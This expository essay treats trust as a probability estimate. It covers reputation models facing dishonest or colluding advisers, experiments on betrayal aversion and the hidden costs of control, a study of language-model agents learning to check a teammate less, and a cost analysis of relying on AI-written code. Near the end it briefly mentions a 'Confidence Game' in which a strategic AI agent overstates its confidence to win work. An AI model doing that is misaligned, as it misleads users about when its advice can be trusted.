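The theorem shows that advice can be informative even when most advisers are dishonest, unless the adviser has had only one dealing. But the advice may contain too little information to act on. With 25% of advisers honest, a perfect report raises the buyer's estimate from 50% to 54%. A buyer that gains 10 from a good order and loses 40 on a bad one needs an estimate of at least 80%, so one such report wouldn't persuade it to order even if three quarters of advisers were honest.

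A longer record makes a report more informative because liars have more false numbers to choose from, while honest advisers all give the true one. With 100 dealings and 25% of advisers honest, a report carries 0.86 bits. However, distinguishing 62 successes from 63 counts as much in this measure as distinguishing 62 from none, and few buyers care whether the number is 62 or 63.

A buyer uses the adviser's observations only to learn the supplier's success rate. The threshold for hiding that rate completely is the same. Above it, a liar should prefer large lies to small ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the adviser has had two dealings and is honest with probability 2/3. A liar that saw two failures does better by claiming two successes 71% of the time and one success 29% of the time than by dividing its lies equally. After one success and one failure, it should tell the truth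 about 2% of the time.

### Discounting, reinterpreting and assuming the worst

A real buyer doesn't know p and has to learn about its advisers from experience. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes a model, also included in Jelenc and colleagues' comparison, that discounts each adviser according to its past accuracy. Suppose an adviser reports 18 successes and 2 failures. The buyer checks what happened after this adviser's earlier reports that were similarly positive, and finds that nine of the ten deliveries succeeded. The model's formula gives a 68% probability that such reports from this adviser are accurate. The buyer therefore moves the average and spread 68% of the way from the values for complete ignorance to the values the report implies, after which the 20 dealings count as about 5.3 successes and 1.1 failures. This also protects the buyer from an adviser that claims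 thousands of dealings to outweigh the others.

Teacy and colleagues tested the model on buyers who had no experience with the suppliers and had to rely on 20 advisers. Advisers who lied reported a success rate of 1 minus the true one. When half the advisers were liars, the buyers' estimates were still better than if they had assumed a 50% success rate for every supplier. When all the advisers were liars, the estimates were worse than that, although they improved as the buyers learned whom to discount.

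Yet a buyer surrounded by such liars could learn everything about the suppliers by reversing what the liars said. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents a model called BLADE that can do this. It learns what each adviser's ratings mean by comparing them with the buyer's own experience. For example, a buyer may know that a seller delivers on time nine times out of ten, while an adviser reports being unsatisfied with that seller just as often. If the same adviser is mostly satisfied with an unknown seller, the buyer concludes that the unknown seller is usually late. The buyer doesn't need to know whether the adviser is lying or cares about something other than punctuality.

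In Regan and colleagues' simulations, BLADE's error stayed the same however many advisers reported the opposite of what they saw, while the errors of TRAVOS and a beta model rose. When advisers' reports were merely noisy, BLADE did about as well as the others. BLADE needs sellers that both the buyer and the adviser know, and advisers that treat all sellers alike. It would not detect an adviser that reports accurately on every seller except the one that pays it. Regan and colleagues expect other advisers' reports to outweigh that adviser's, which is reasonable only if most of them aren't paid by the same seller.

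Wang and colleagues propose a third approach, in which the buyer interprets every report as if dishonest advisers were using the worst-case strategy. They compared it with TRAVOS, BLADE and MET, a model that uses evolutionary computation to cope with four common attacks and combines reports in a weighted average. They scored each method's forecasts of the supplier's success rate from a report by how surprising the true rate was, on average, given the forecast. Under the worst-case attack, their method beat the other three, whose forecasts were too confident, whenever the reports contained any information. With TRAVOS and MET, forecasts at first got worse as the share of honest advisers rose, because the forecasts became more confident faster than the reports became more reliable.

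That result was almost guaranteed, because the winning method knew both the true p and the liars' strategy. Two further tests are more informative. The method was still the most accurate when the liars used 90 other strategies, which were randomly generated and mixed with the worst case in varying proportions. It also improved on TRAVOS and MET when it used those methods' imperfect estimates of the advisers' honesty. But random strategies spread lies around much as the worst case does, whereas real liars are often shills, who praise one supplier whatever they have seen.

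The lying strategy that hides the most information isn't necessarily the one that harms the buyer most, so a buyer that assumes this worst case can still make bad decisions. Suppose half the advisers are honest and the other half are shills, who always report five successes out of five. A buyer that assumes the worst-case strategy will think such a report is 50% likely to be true and put the next delivery's chance of success at 64%. The correct figures are 29% and 55%. The buyer's average surprise over all reports is no greater than it expected, because it also underrates the less enthusiastic reports, which are all true. But buyers order based on enthusiastic reports, so a buyer that needed a 60% chance of success would order when it shouldn't.

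The information measure also implies that a buyer should never block an adviser. *How to Use Information Theory to Mitigate Unfair Rating Attacks* (2016), by Muller, Wang and colleagues, concludes that blocking suspicious advisers can only make a rating system less robust, though a buyer that can use only a few ratings should choose the less suspicious advisers. This assumes that the buyer interprets reports correctly. A buyer that takes them at face value or misjudges the liars' strategy may well be better off blocking suspicious advisers.

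### Advisers who act together

Fake accounts and cartels can coordinate their lies. Wang, Muller and colleagues measure the effect of this coordination in *Quantifying Robustness of Trust Systems against Collusive Unfair Rating Attacks*. In their model, each adviser gives a positive or negative verdict, and the buyer knows how many advisers are colluding but not which ones.

Suppose two out of four advisers collude. If their true opinions agree, both lie, and if their opinions differ, both tell the truth. The buyer receives three positive verdicts and one negative. Three of the six possible pairs of colluders include the adviser with the negative verdict, and in those cases all four verdicts are true. In the other three cases, both colluders reported "positive" when their true opinions were negative. The buyer should therefore assign a probability of 1/2 to all four verdicts being true and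 1/6 to each of the three alternatives. Its uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 1.79, so it has learned 2.21 bits.

The colluders could do much better. Two liars can falsify none, one or two of the four verdicts, which gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 possible patterns. The strongest attack makes all 11 equally likely and leaves the buyer with 4 − log₂ 11 = 0.54 bits of information. Each colluder then tells the truth with probability 3/11.

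Wang and colleagues found that the attacks researchers normally use to test trust models are far weaker than the strongest possible ones. In one common test, 20 out of 100 advisers praise the target regardless, which leaves the buyer with 61 of the original 100 bits. The strongest attack by the same 20 advisers would leave about 31. So a model that passes the usual test may still fail against a stronger attack.

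Collusion makes little difference to how much the buyer learns. With ten attackers among 30 advisers, the buyer learns at least 4.38 bits if the attackers act independently and at least 4.34 if they collude. Wang and colleagues suspect that even this small gap exists only because the buyer knows the number of attackers, and that collusion mainly helps attackers hide how many of them there are.

The calculation treats advisers' opinions as independent, but advisers who rate the same supplier usually have similar experiences, and then coordination among liars can matter more. Suppose four advisers all know whether a supplier is good, and three of them are liars. If the liars agree that one will tell the truth and two will lie, the vote is always two against two and the buyer learns nothing. Liars who each decide at random will sometimes fail to produce a tie. A buyer facing fake accounts also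 cannot know how many there are, and their number matters far more than whether they coordinate.

### When everyone judges everyone

So far, the buyer has judged its advisers by something it could check or already knew. People often have only what others say, including what they say about each other. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, studied this situation with agents that talk in pairs about how honest one of the group is. Most of the simulations have three agents: Red, who is honest 27% of the time, Cyan (80%) and Black (97%).

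An honest agent states its real opinion. A liar starts from what it thinks the listener already believes and shifts it upwards for itself and its friends and downwards for its enemies. The speaker blushes at one lie in ten, which reveals the lie. Agents know how often they have lied, but they must infer everyone else's honesty from blushes, confessions and the messages themselves. Most agents trust a message less if believing it would change their opinion a lot. They measure that change by relative entropy and compare it with the typical change for the last ten messages.

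This is a sensible way to catch clumsy liars, but it penalizes honest agents that disagree with the group. Across 100 runs with ordinary agents, Black's reputation clustered around 0.93, close to its true honesty, and around 0.33. Black said what it believed even when the others disagreed, while liars told listeners roughly what those listeners already thought. Red's average reputation was 0.4 when it lied in every conversation and 0.2 when it lied less often.

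Enßlin and colleagues also had Red repeatedly tell three completely honest listeners that it was almost perfectly honest. The listeners who weren't already well disposed to Red became more sceptical at first. But after five rounds, so many of the messages they had recently received were surprising that Red's claims no longer stood out, and they began to believe Red. The listener with the lowest initial opinion of Red changed its mind the most. When the listeners could talk to each other, two of them came to trust each other and rejected Red. The third, which had been the most sceptical, fell out with both and ended up believing Red more than it had when the listeners couldn't talk.

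The agents also break the rule about repeated reports from one source, because they can't tell when a message repeats something they said earlier. In one run, all three agents, including Cyan, became confident in an estimate of Cyan's honesty that was too low, even though Cyan had a record of its own statements. Enßlin and colleagues describe their results as possible scenarios, not proofs. They invented many of the rules themselves, and some of the patterns were weaker with four or five agents.

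The agents have limited memories, and can't store a thought such as "either Red or Black is lying, but not both". This may contribute to their disagreements, but Bayesian models of source reliability show that the beliefs of agents with perfect memories can diverge too.

In a model that the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use, a source is either reliable or answers at random. Suppose two buyers both think these equally likely, and that a random source says "yes" half the time. One buyer is 80% sure that Cedar has improved, and the other is 20% sure. When the source says that Cedar has improved, their estimates rise to 92% and 43%. But they also judge the source by how well its answer fits what they already believed, so the first buyer now thinks it 62% likely to be reliable, and the second 29%. If the source then makes a claim about Birch that both buyers had considered 50% likely,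 both raise their estimates, but by different amounts, the first to 81% and the second to 64%.

This changes if a source can be systematically wrong. Sources can be in the simulations of Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, where agents work out the answer to a question and the reliability of their sources at the same time. Suppose the source is equally likely to be honest and right 90% of the time or a liar and wrong 90% of the time. It reports that three separate inspections all found that Cedar had improved. An honest source is as likely to make these reports if Cedar has improved as a liar is if it hasn't, so neither buyer changes its mind about Cedar. However, the first buyer is now 80% sure that the source is honest, and the second is 80% sure that it is a liar. When the source makes its claim about Birch, the first buyer's estimate rises from 50% to 74% and the second's falls to 26%.

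These buyers had the same opinions of the source and Birch, had the same evidence, and followed Bayes' rule exactly. Each will now judge other sources partly by what they say about Birch, so the disagreement can spread. Olsson found that whole groups of such agents can polarize in this way. The two buyers lack an outcome that both can check. If they learned for certain that Cedar had improved, both would be more than 99% sure that the source was honest and 90% sure that its claim about Birch was true.

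## Whether people and AI agents trust as expectations alone predict

Under Coleman's rule, a truster needs only two numbers: the probability that the trustee will perform, and the lowest probability at which relying on the trustee is worthwhile. So it should not matter whether a person, a lottery or a machine produces the outcome. Experimenters have tested this on people for over twenty years and have recently begun to test it on AI agents.

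Trusters may depart from the rule for several reasons. People may care about something besides the payoffs, such as not being cheated. This is compatible with treating trust as an estimate, because it changes how bad a failure is for them but not how likely it is. People may also misjudge the odds. The informational models would then describe them poorly, though a purchasing program could still use the models. Or the truster may have a different idea of how its partner works, and so draw a different conclusion from the same record. An estimate can account for this too, as when the buyer wondered whether Elm was an opportunist.

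### A person or an urn

In 2004, Bohnet and Zeckhauser offered students in the Boston area a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 if it went well and $8 if it went badly. For some students, a stranger in the same room decided the outcome. The stranger would earn $15 by choosing the good outcome and $22 by choosing the bad one, and so had a reason to cheat. For others, a draw from an urn decided the outcome, and a stranger with no say received the same amounts. A third group gambled on the urn with nobody else involved.

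The students didn't know the odds. Each stated the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would take the gamble. If the actual chance was at least that high, they took it, and otherwise they got the $10. Overstating this threshold could only make them miss a gamble they wanted, and understating it could only give them one they didn't want, so their best strategy was to answer truthfully. The actual chance was about 29%, because 9 of the 31 strangers who had a choice picked the good outcome, and the experimenters filled the urn to match that proportion.

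| Who decides the outcome | Students stating a threshold | Mean threshold | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The urn, nobody else paid | 25 | 37% | 30% |
| The urn, a stranger also paid | 29 | 32% | 29% |
| The stranger | 31 | 54% | 50% |

A gamble that gains 5 or loses 2 breaks even when the chance of winning is 2/7, or 29%. Students who faced the urn set thresholds not far above that, while those who faced a person wanted much better odds. Paying a second person made no significant difference by itself, so neither generosity nor envy explains the gap. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to the harm of being betrayed, beyond the money lost. This fits Baier's view that someone who breaks our trust lets us down in a way that a broken clock doesn't.

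A later paper on the same experiment, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, gives a formula for the size of this cost. Let the good outcome be worth 1 and the bad one 0. If a person's threshold is s when chance decides, and betrayal costs an extra b, their threshold when another person decides is

(s + b) / (1 + b).

With thresholds of 0.32 and 0.54, b is 0.48, or nearly half of the $7 difference between the good and bad outcomes. So the average student acted as if being cheated cost about $3 more than the money lost. Coleman's rule can easily include such a cost. If the buyer with the 80% threshold minded being cheated as much as losing another 20, its threshold would rise to 86%, but its estimates of its suppliers would stay the same.

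Bohnet and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, which brought the total to 833 students. On average, thresholds were 15 percentage points higher when a person decided than when chance did. The gap was 25 points in Oman, 22 in the United States, 16 in Turkey and 11 in Switzerland. The gaps of 9 points in China and 8 in Brazil were not statistically significant.

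They argue that pessimism about strangers can't explain the gap. A threshold is the lowest chance a student would accept, not the chance they expect, so two students with the same preferences should state the same threshold even if one expects most strangers to cheat and the other expects hardly any to. This is correct for students who fully understood the question, but the question was unusual. The most common answer in the American trust game was 75%. By the formula, a student who would accept 29% from an urn but demands 75% from a person acts as if being cheated out of $2 were as bad as losing almost another $13. Some students who answered 75% may instead have been guessing how many people are trustworthy, or saying how many ought to be.

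Bohnet and Zeckhauser also concede that their thresholds can't separate a dislike of betrayal from other dislikes. People may dislike giving up control to someone else, having to judge a stranger, or owing their winnings to a stranger's kindness. These are all preferences, so they would affect the threshold but not the estimate.

### Trusting against the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found that people can also be more willing to risk money on a stranger than on a draw from an urn. They gave students at Cornell University $5 to keep or hand to an anonymous stranger. If a student handed it over, the experimenters raised it to $20, and the stranger either returned $10 or kept everything. The students also decided whether to bet $5 on a draw from an urn to win $10. The experimenters told 40 students that the chance of getting the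 $10 was 80% in both cases, and the other 35 that it was 46%.

| Stated chance of a good result | Bet on the urn | Trusted the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 70% |
| 46% | 29% | 54% |

At 46% odds, risking the $5 returns $4.60 on average, so anyone who dislikes risk or is indifferent to it should keep the money. Most students kept it when the outcome depended on a draw from an urn, but more than half handed it to a stranger. They knew the odds, so they probably weren't misjudging them. The drop in trust from 70% to 54% wasn't statistically significant, but in a group of 75, that doesn't show that the odds are irrelevant to trust. The odds affected trust significantly less than they affected bets on the urn.

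Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust versus Rationality* that people hand money to a stranger because of a social norm: refusing would insult the stranger's character. In one of their experiments, 67% of participants trusted a partner who could choose what to return, but only 44% did so when the partner had to flip a coin, although the coin slightly improved the odds. Betrayal aversion predicts the opposite, because a coin can't betray anyone. Dunning and colleagues also found that 41% of those who trusted either didn't want to or were ambivalent about it, while only 18% had such doubts about whether they should.

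Whether people trust also depends on the situation they think they are in. Dunning and colleagues offered students the same payoffs in two forms, a trust game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players move at once. In one study, 63% trusted in the trust game but only 31% cooperated in the dilemma. In another, the figures were 56% and 36%. The students expected slightly better behaviour from their partners in the trust game, but this explains only part of the difference. When the experimenters pointed out that the two games were nearly equivalent, many students looked puzzled and went back through their questionnaires.

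Participants in these experiments also underestimated strangers. In an earlier study that Dunning and colleagues describe, students thought on average that 45% of strangers would return the money, but 79% did. The students wanted a 62% chance before they would take the equivalent bet. Based on each student's own two figures, only 30% should have trusted, but 64% did. Those who trusted despite their expectations therefore did better, on average, than if they had acted on them. Looking only at how often people trusted would have hidden their pessimism, because the norm more than offset it.

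Expectations still have some influence. In data that Dunning and colleagues pooled from several studies, expectations explained 9% of the variation in who trusted, while how uneasy people felt about refusing explained 13%. However, these percentages depend on how much expectations vary among participants. If everyone had held the same expectation, it would have explained none of the variation, however much each person relied on it.

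Fetchenhauer and Dunning think that both research groups are right about different situations. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's students set terms for dealing with someone from a pool of strangers, which is a little like deciding whether to enter a market, while the Cornell students had to say yes or no to a particular person. In another of Fetchenhauer and Dunning's studies, over 60% of participants trusted when they already had a partner, compared with roughly 35% when they would get one only by handing over the money. A simpler explanation is that a stranger whom nobody trusted got nothing in the Cornell game but $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's. But Dunning and colleagues report that giving the stranger $5 at the start didn't reduce trust.

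In *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (2020), the same researchers, Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, ran two larger studies with 841 participants and matched the odds that people perceived in the trust game and the lottery. They again found more willingness to risk money on a person and no sign of betrayal aversion. *On the Economics and Biology of Trust* counts betrayal aversion among the social preferences that make trusting more than a special case of risk-taking. The two papers agree that people treat a bet on a person differently from other bets, but disagree about whether they are more or less willing to take it. *Decomposing Trust*, by Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues, compares a trust game with versions that each remove one or more of the suspected causes (attitudes to risk, concern about who gets what, betrayal aversion and beliefs),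 which is a better way to settle the disagreement than another comparison between a trust game and a lottery.

The same expectations can produce very different amounts of reliance, which makes it harder to infer trust from behaviour. A customer may stay with a supplier because they think well of it or because they are too embarrassed to leave. A purchasing program that feels no embarrassment has no reason to imitate the Boston or Cornell students, but it may have to predict people who behave like them.

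### Control that lowers effort

Keren's truster regards trust as a reason not to take precautions, even free ones. A truster may also have a practical reason to skip a precaution, because the trustee may resent it and do less. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a game between two students, an agent and a principal. The agent had 120 points and could transfer any number to the principal, who received double the amount transferred. The principal first decided whether to let the agent choose freely or to impose a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session.

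*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) describes an earlier experiment, which the three researchers later repeated. Principals could require agents to transfer a minimum amount or leave them free to choose. A selfish agent transfers nothing if left free and the minimum if controlled, so control should never hurt the principal. Yet most agents gave less under a minimum of 5 or 10 than they gave freely, and principals who imposed one earned less on average. With a minimum of 20, the gain from selfish agents and the loss from offended ones roughly cancelled out. A clear majority of principals anticipated the problem and left agents free at the two lower levels, as did about half at the highest. Between 134 and 144 students took part at each level.

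Suppose the minimum is 10, selfish agents give 0 if free and 10 if controlled, and generous agents give 30 if free and 20 if controlled. The principal then gains from control only if more than half the agents are selfish. A higher minimum makes selfish agents give more, which is presumably why control did less damage when the minimum was 20.

Agents seem to have reacted more to the principal's decision to restrict them than to the restriction itself. When the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum of 10, the negative effect disappeared. Most of the agents who gave less under control told Falk and Kosfeld that they saw the control as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

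Ploner and colleagues repeated the two lower levels three times, with 364 students in Jena and Trento. They mostly found a small negative reaction to control, which rarely outweighed the benefit of forcing selfish agents to give something. They conclude that the original result depended on who took part. When asked about imaginary workplaces, the same students reported much lower motivation under control, as Falk and Kosfeld's respondents had. When Ploner and colleagues paid another 228 students a flat fee, so that transfers in the game cost nothing, control again did more harm than good. People apparently object to control more readily when objecting is free, so an employer who asks staff how they would react to monitoring will probably get an overly pessimistic answer.

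These experiments tested only a minimum, but inspections can also cause offence and so change the conduct they are supposed to measure. Inspecting an order from Ash costs the buyer 3 but raises the order's net value from 5 to 6. If Ash resents the inspections and its rate of acceptable deliveries drops from 90% to 78%, an inspected order is worth only 0.78 × 10 − 3 = 4.8, so the buyer would do better not to inspect.

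Inspection records can mislead a buyer about whether it needs to inspect. A buyer that has always inspected Ash sees a 78% supplier and calculates that an uninspected order would lose 1 on average, so it wrongly concludes that it needs the inspections. It may make the opposite mistake with an opportunist, whose record looks excellent because of the inspections, and conclude that it can stop them. The buyer could find out which kind of supplier it has by suspending inspections for a few randomly chosen months and counting the parts that fail in use.

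Sierra and Debenham's forecast, P(b′|b), depends only on what the supplier agreed to, so it can't represent either case. Adding the buyer's own conduct as a condition would fix this. The hidden costs of control are therefore a reason to change the estimate slightly rather than abandon it. Ploner and colleagues' results suggest that the correction will often be small.

### When AI agents stop checking

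Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much an agent spends to check its teammates. Four agents have to assemble a four-part password to escape from a room. Each agent can see one arithmetic puzzle, and for the other three it sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score, and the rest get nothing.

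Three of the agents run the same language model. The fourth, D, follows a script that makes its answers right or wrong on a schedule. Checking D therefore can't offend it or make it more careful, which removes the difficulty that Falk and Kosfeld found with people.

A model that rarely checks may be trusting or merely careless, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. The table's "reliable D" column covers games in which the agents remembered earlier games and D was always right. The last two columns give the share of all checks that went to D's puzzle, first for agents without memory and then for agents with memory when D had failed only in the first game.

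| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, reliable D | Reduction | Aimed at D, no memory | Aimed at D, one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 14% | 20% |
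| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 26% | 22% |

Four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini's reduction was smaller, and Chen's account is inconsistent on whether it is statistically significant. We would expect the large reductions if the models were estimating their partner's reliability, since a check is less useful when the partner is more likely to be right. Chen accepts that the models may partly be doing Bayesian updating but still calls the result trust, meaning restraint that depends on a partner's record.

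It is less clear whom the models came to trust. Without memory, GPT-5.1 aimed only 7% of its 2.8 checks per game at D, or about one check every five games. It had few checks on D to cut, so nearly all of its reduction was in checks on the other agents, which were copies of itself. The same is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even for Opus, checks on D made up only about 30% of the reduction. The models may have learned that the whole team was reliable, or just that the game usually went well without much checking.

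Chen argues that a model that had only learned to save coins would have saved them whatever D's record was. After a single failure by D in the first game, three of the four models checked more over the next ten games than they did with a D that never failed. Opus averaged 2.11 checks per game, GPT-5.1 averaged 1.18 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 2.76. Sonnet averaged 2.19, about the same as with a D that never failed. When D instead failed in the fourth and fifth games, after three good ones, Sonnet's checking rose to 2.87 and Opus's to 2.51.

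After the early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, while Opus and Sonnet kept spreading theirs over the whole team. The agents never saw D give a wrong answer; they saw a volunteer die, or two rival answers to the same puzzle with different endorsers. A volunteer's death shows that something in the password was wrong but not which part, so an agent with only that clue has some reason to check everyone.

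### Two failures together and two apart

Chen also kept the number of failures at two and varied their timing over eleven games. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D, and Opus 53%. When D failed in the first and fifth games, the shares were only 24% and 37%. The timing affected whom they checked, but the total number of checks hardly differed, at 2.1 per game for Sonnet and 2.2 or 2.3 for Opus. Consecutive failures did not always draw more of Opus's checks, however. When D failed in the fourth and fifth games, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, less than when the failures were apart.

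A simple count of successes and failures can't explain such differences. By Laplace's rule, nine successes and two failures, in any order, give a 77% chance of success. A buyer that forgets old results should be slightly more suspicious when the failures are apart, because one of them is more recent. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, its final estimate is 79% in that case and 80% when D failed in the first two games.

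A more elaborate model of the partner doesn't obviously help either. Suppose one kind of partner fails at random in one game out of six, and another has bad spells, failing one time in ten after a success but half the time after a failure. Both fail equally often in the long run. Failures in the first two games favour the partner with bad spells by 3.3 to 1, while failures in the first and fifth favour the random one by 2.7 to 1. But after a run of successes, the partner with bad spells is safer. An agent that initially considered the two kinds equally likely would end up putting the chance of another failure at 12% if the failures were consecutive and 15% if they were separated.

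Chen attributes this to the agents' memory. They carry a running summary from game to game, which may turn two failures in a row into "D is unreliable" but not two scattered failures. If so, the belief is biased because the summary discards information. A designer could test this by giving the agents a plain tally of D's results.

The two schedules may also have given the agents different evidence. After a failure in the first game, agents that suspect D may check its puzzle in the second game and catch the next error directly. By the fifth game, they may have stopped checking, and then a second failure would be visible only as a dead volunteer, which doesn't show that D was at fault. Agents counting the errors they saw D make would then reach different totals under the two schedules, even though the script had the same number of failures in each. Chen's comparison can't rule this out, so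 it is evidence against the idea that agents tally D's actual failures, but not yet against the idea that they do Bayesian updating on what they observe.

In the last three games, the models also differed in how a good start affected the share of checks they aimed at D. Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D when the two failures followed three good games, and 55% when they came at the beginning. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead aimed a larger share at D when the failures followed good games (92% versus 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% versus 21% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). With ten runs for each schedule and only a few checks per game, some of these differences may be chance.

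### The cost of never deciding

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to trust its teammates, had the lowest score under every schedule, between 0.69 and 1.17 coins per agent per game. GPT-5.1 had the highest, between 2.60 and 3.80. In the games where D sometimes failed, Flash kept checking while the game eliminated its agents one by one, and only 44% of them survived, compared with 74–84% for the other models. Hardly any died from a wrong password, and 99% of the deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered.

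Part of this follows from the rules, because an agent can't check and volunteer in the same round. Flash may also have been a weaker player in general, which would explain both the excessive checking and the failure to commit. Forming trust, as Chen measures it, doesn't guarantee a good score either. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4-mini scored 3.44, ahead of Opus at 3.39 and Sonnet at 3.08, although it reduced its checking much less than they did. It had checked so little to begin with that it still made the fewest checks of the three. Checking less improved scores in those games whatever the reason for it, and a careless model would have done just as well while D was always right.

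The games in which D failed are a better test of judgement, and the models ranked differently in them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 3.79 coins with a reliable D to 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet fell only from 3.08 to 2.71. Chen stresses that these scores depend on the payoffs of a single game, with five runs per model for the reliable D and ten for each schedule of failures. The study also compares each model with its own memoryless version rather than with the amount of checking that would have earned the most. Flash's caution might have been the best policy of the six if waiting had been safe and a wrong password had killed the whole team.

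## When to rely on an AI system

To judge whether the agents in Chen's game checked too much or too little, we need to know the best amount of checking, which depends on the chance of failure and on how much an agent loses with each choice. The same calculation applies to a person who uses an AI system.

### Rely, check or do the work oneself

Suppose a programmer can have an AI system write a piece of code. Writing it herself would cost 20 in working time. If she uses the system's code unread and it is wrong, she loses 100. She can also review the code for 4, and if she finds an error, she writes the code herself. Assume for now that a review finds every error. If q is the chance that the code is wrong, her average costs are

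relying = 100q, reviewing = 4 + 20q, doing it herself = 20.

If she had no time for reviews, she should rely on the system when 100q is less than 20, which means when it is right more than 80% of the time. In general, if d is the cost of doing the work and L is the loss from an unnoticed error, she should rely on the system when its chance p of being right satisfies

p > 1 − d/L.

This is Coleman's rule with a gain of d and a loss of L − d.

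If she can review the code, she should use it unread when the chance of an error is below 5%, review it when the chance is between 5% and 80%, and not use the system when the chance is above 80%. Being able to review makes her less willing to use code unread but much more willing to use an unreliable system.

Real reviews find only a share s of the errors, so the average cost of a review is 4 + q · [20s + 100(1 − s)], and the range in which it is worthwhile shrinks quickly as s falls.

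| Errors the review finds | Rely if the chance of error is | Review if it is | Do it herself if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 5% | 5–80% | above 80% |
| 75% | below 7% | 7–40% | above 40% |
| 50% | below 10% | 10–27% | above 27% |
| 25% | below 20% | never | above 20% |

So she can't judge how useful a system is from its error rate alone. A system that is wrong 30% of the time costs her 10 per task if she notices every error, while one that is wrong only 15% of the time costs her 15 if her reviews find just a quarter of its errors.

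### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much an observation would reduce the programmer's lowest achievable average cost, not counting the cost of the observation itself. If the chance of an error is 10%, then without a review she would rely on the system, at an average cost of 10. A free and perfect review would reduce this to 2, since she would rewrite the code one time in ten. The review is therefore worth 8, so she should pay 4 for it. If the chance of an error is 2%, the review is worth only 1.6.

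The value of information differs from the amount she learns. Reviewing code from a system that is wrong half the time removes 1 bit of uncertainty and is worth 10 to her. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, a review removes only 0.72 bits but is worth 16, because she would do equally well on average by relying on the system or doing the work herself, so she most needs help choosing between them. The value of information also can't be negative for someone who uses it well, whereas Debenham's entropy measure gave a negative value to a reliable warning.

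An observation has no value for a decision if every possible result would lead to the same choice. If she can't review the code, she must either rely on the system or do the work herself. She is 90% sure that the system is a good one, which would be right 95% of the time. If it isn't, it is right 70% of the time. She therefore expects it to be right 92.5% of the time overall, and she relies on it. She could first try it on a problem whose answer she knows. A success would raise her estimate to 93.1%, and a failure would lower it to 85%. Both are above her threshold of 80%, so she would rely on the system either way. The trial therefore has no value for her decision, although it carries about 0.04 bits of information about which kind of system she has.

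Two trials could be worth something even though one is not. Two failures would lower her estimate to 75%, and she would then write the code herself, saving 5 on average. But the chance of two failures is only about 1%, so the two trials are worth 0.06 if she has a single task. If she has a hundred similar tasks and would learn nothing more while doing them, the trials are worth 5.6.

### The right amount of reliance on the wrong advice

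Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected or checked, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have accepted. Counting how often people follow an AI system is not enough to measure either, because someone can follow it at the right rate but on the wrong occasions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Guo, Hullman and colleagues proposed in 2024 to address this problem. The method compares people's rate of adopting advice with a Bayesian benchmark and distinguishes two losses. Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall, and discrimination loss comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

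Suppose a user and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The system is right on 54 of the 60 general questions but only 12 of the 40 specialist ones. If the user can tell the two kinds apart, she should accept the system's advice on all the general questions and keep her own answers on all the specialist ones, which gives her 54 + 28 = 82 correct answers. The table shows three users who don't use this distinction.

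| Advice accepted | Correct answers | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, chosen at random | 53 | 82 | 0 | 29 |
| 80, chosen at random | 60 | 74 | 8 | 14 |
| All 100 | 66 | 66 | 16 | 0 |

The user who accepts advice at exactly the right rate does worst because she accepts it on the wrong occasions. Telling her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not help her choose better ones. She needs a signal that distinguishes good advice from bad, such as a confidence report that is higher when the system is right. In the Confidence Game, a strategic agent removes that signal by overstating its confidence to win work.

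General warnings may not even correct how often people rely on an AI system. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, had 15 people use a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a program estimated both their trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness. When the estimates indicated that someone trusted the chatbot too much, the program advised them to verify the output carefully. Given alone, this warning left the person's estimated trust unchanged in 21 of 26 cases. The study is small, and its designers chose many of the numbers behind the estimates by hand, but it is plausible that users ignore a standing notice.

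### How well language models choose

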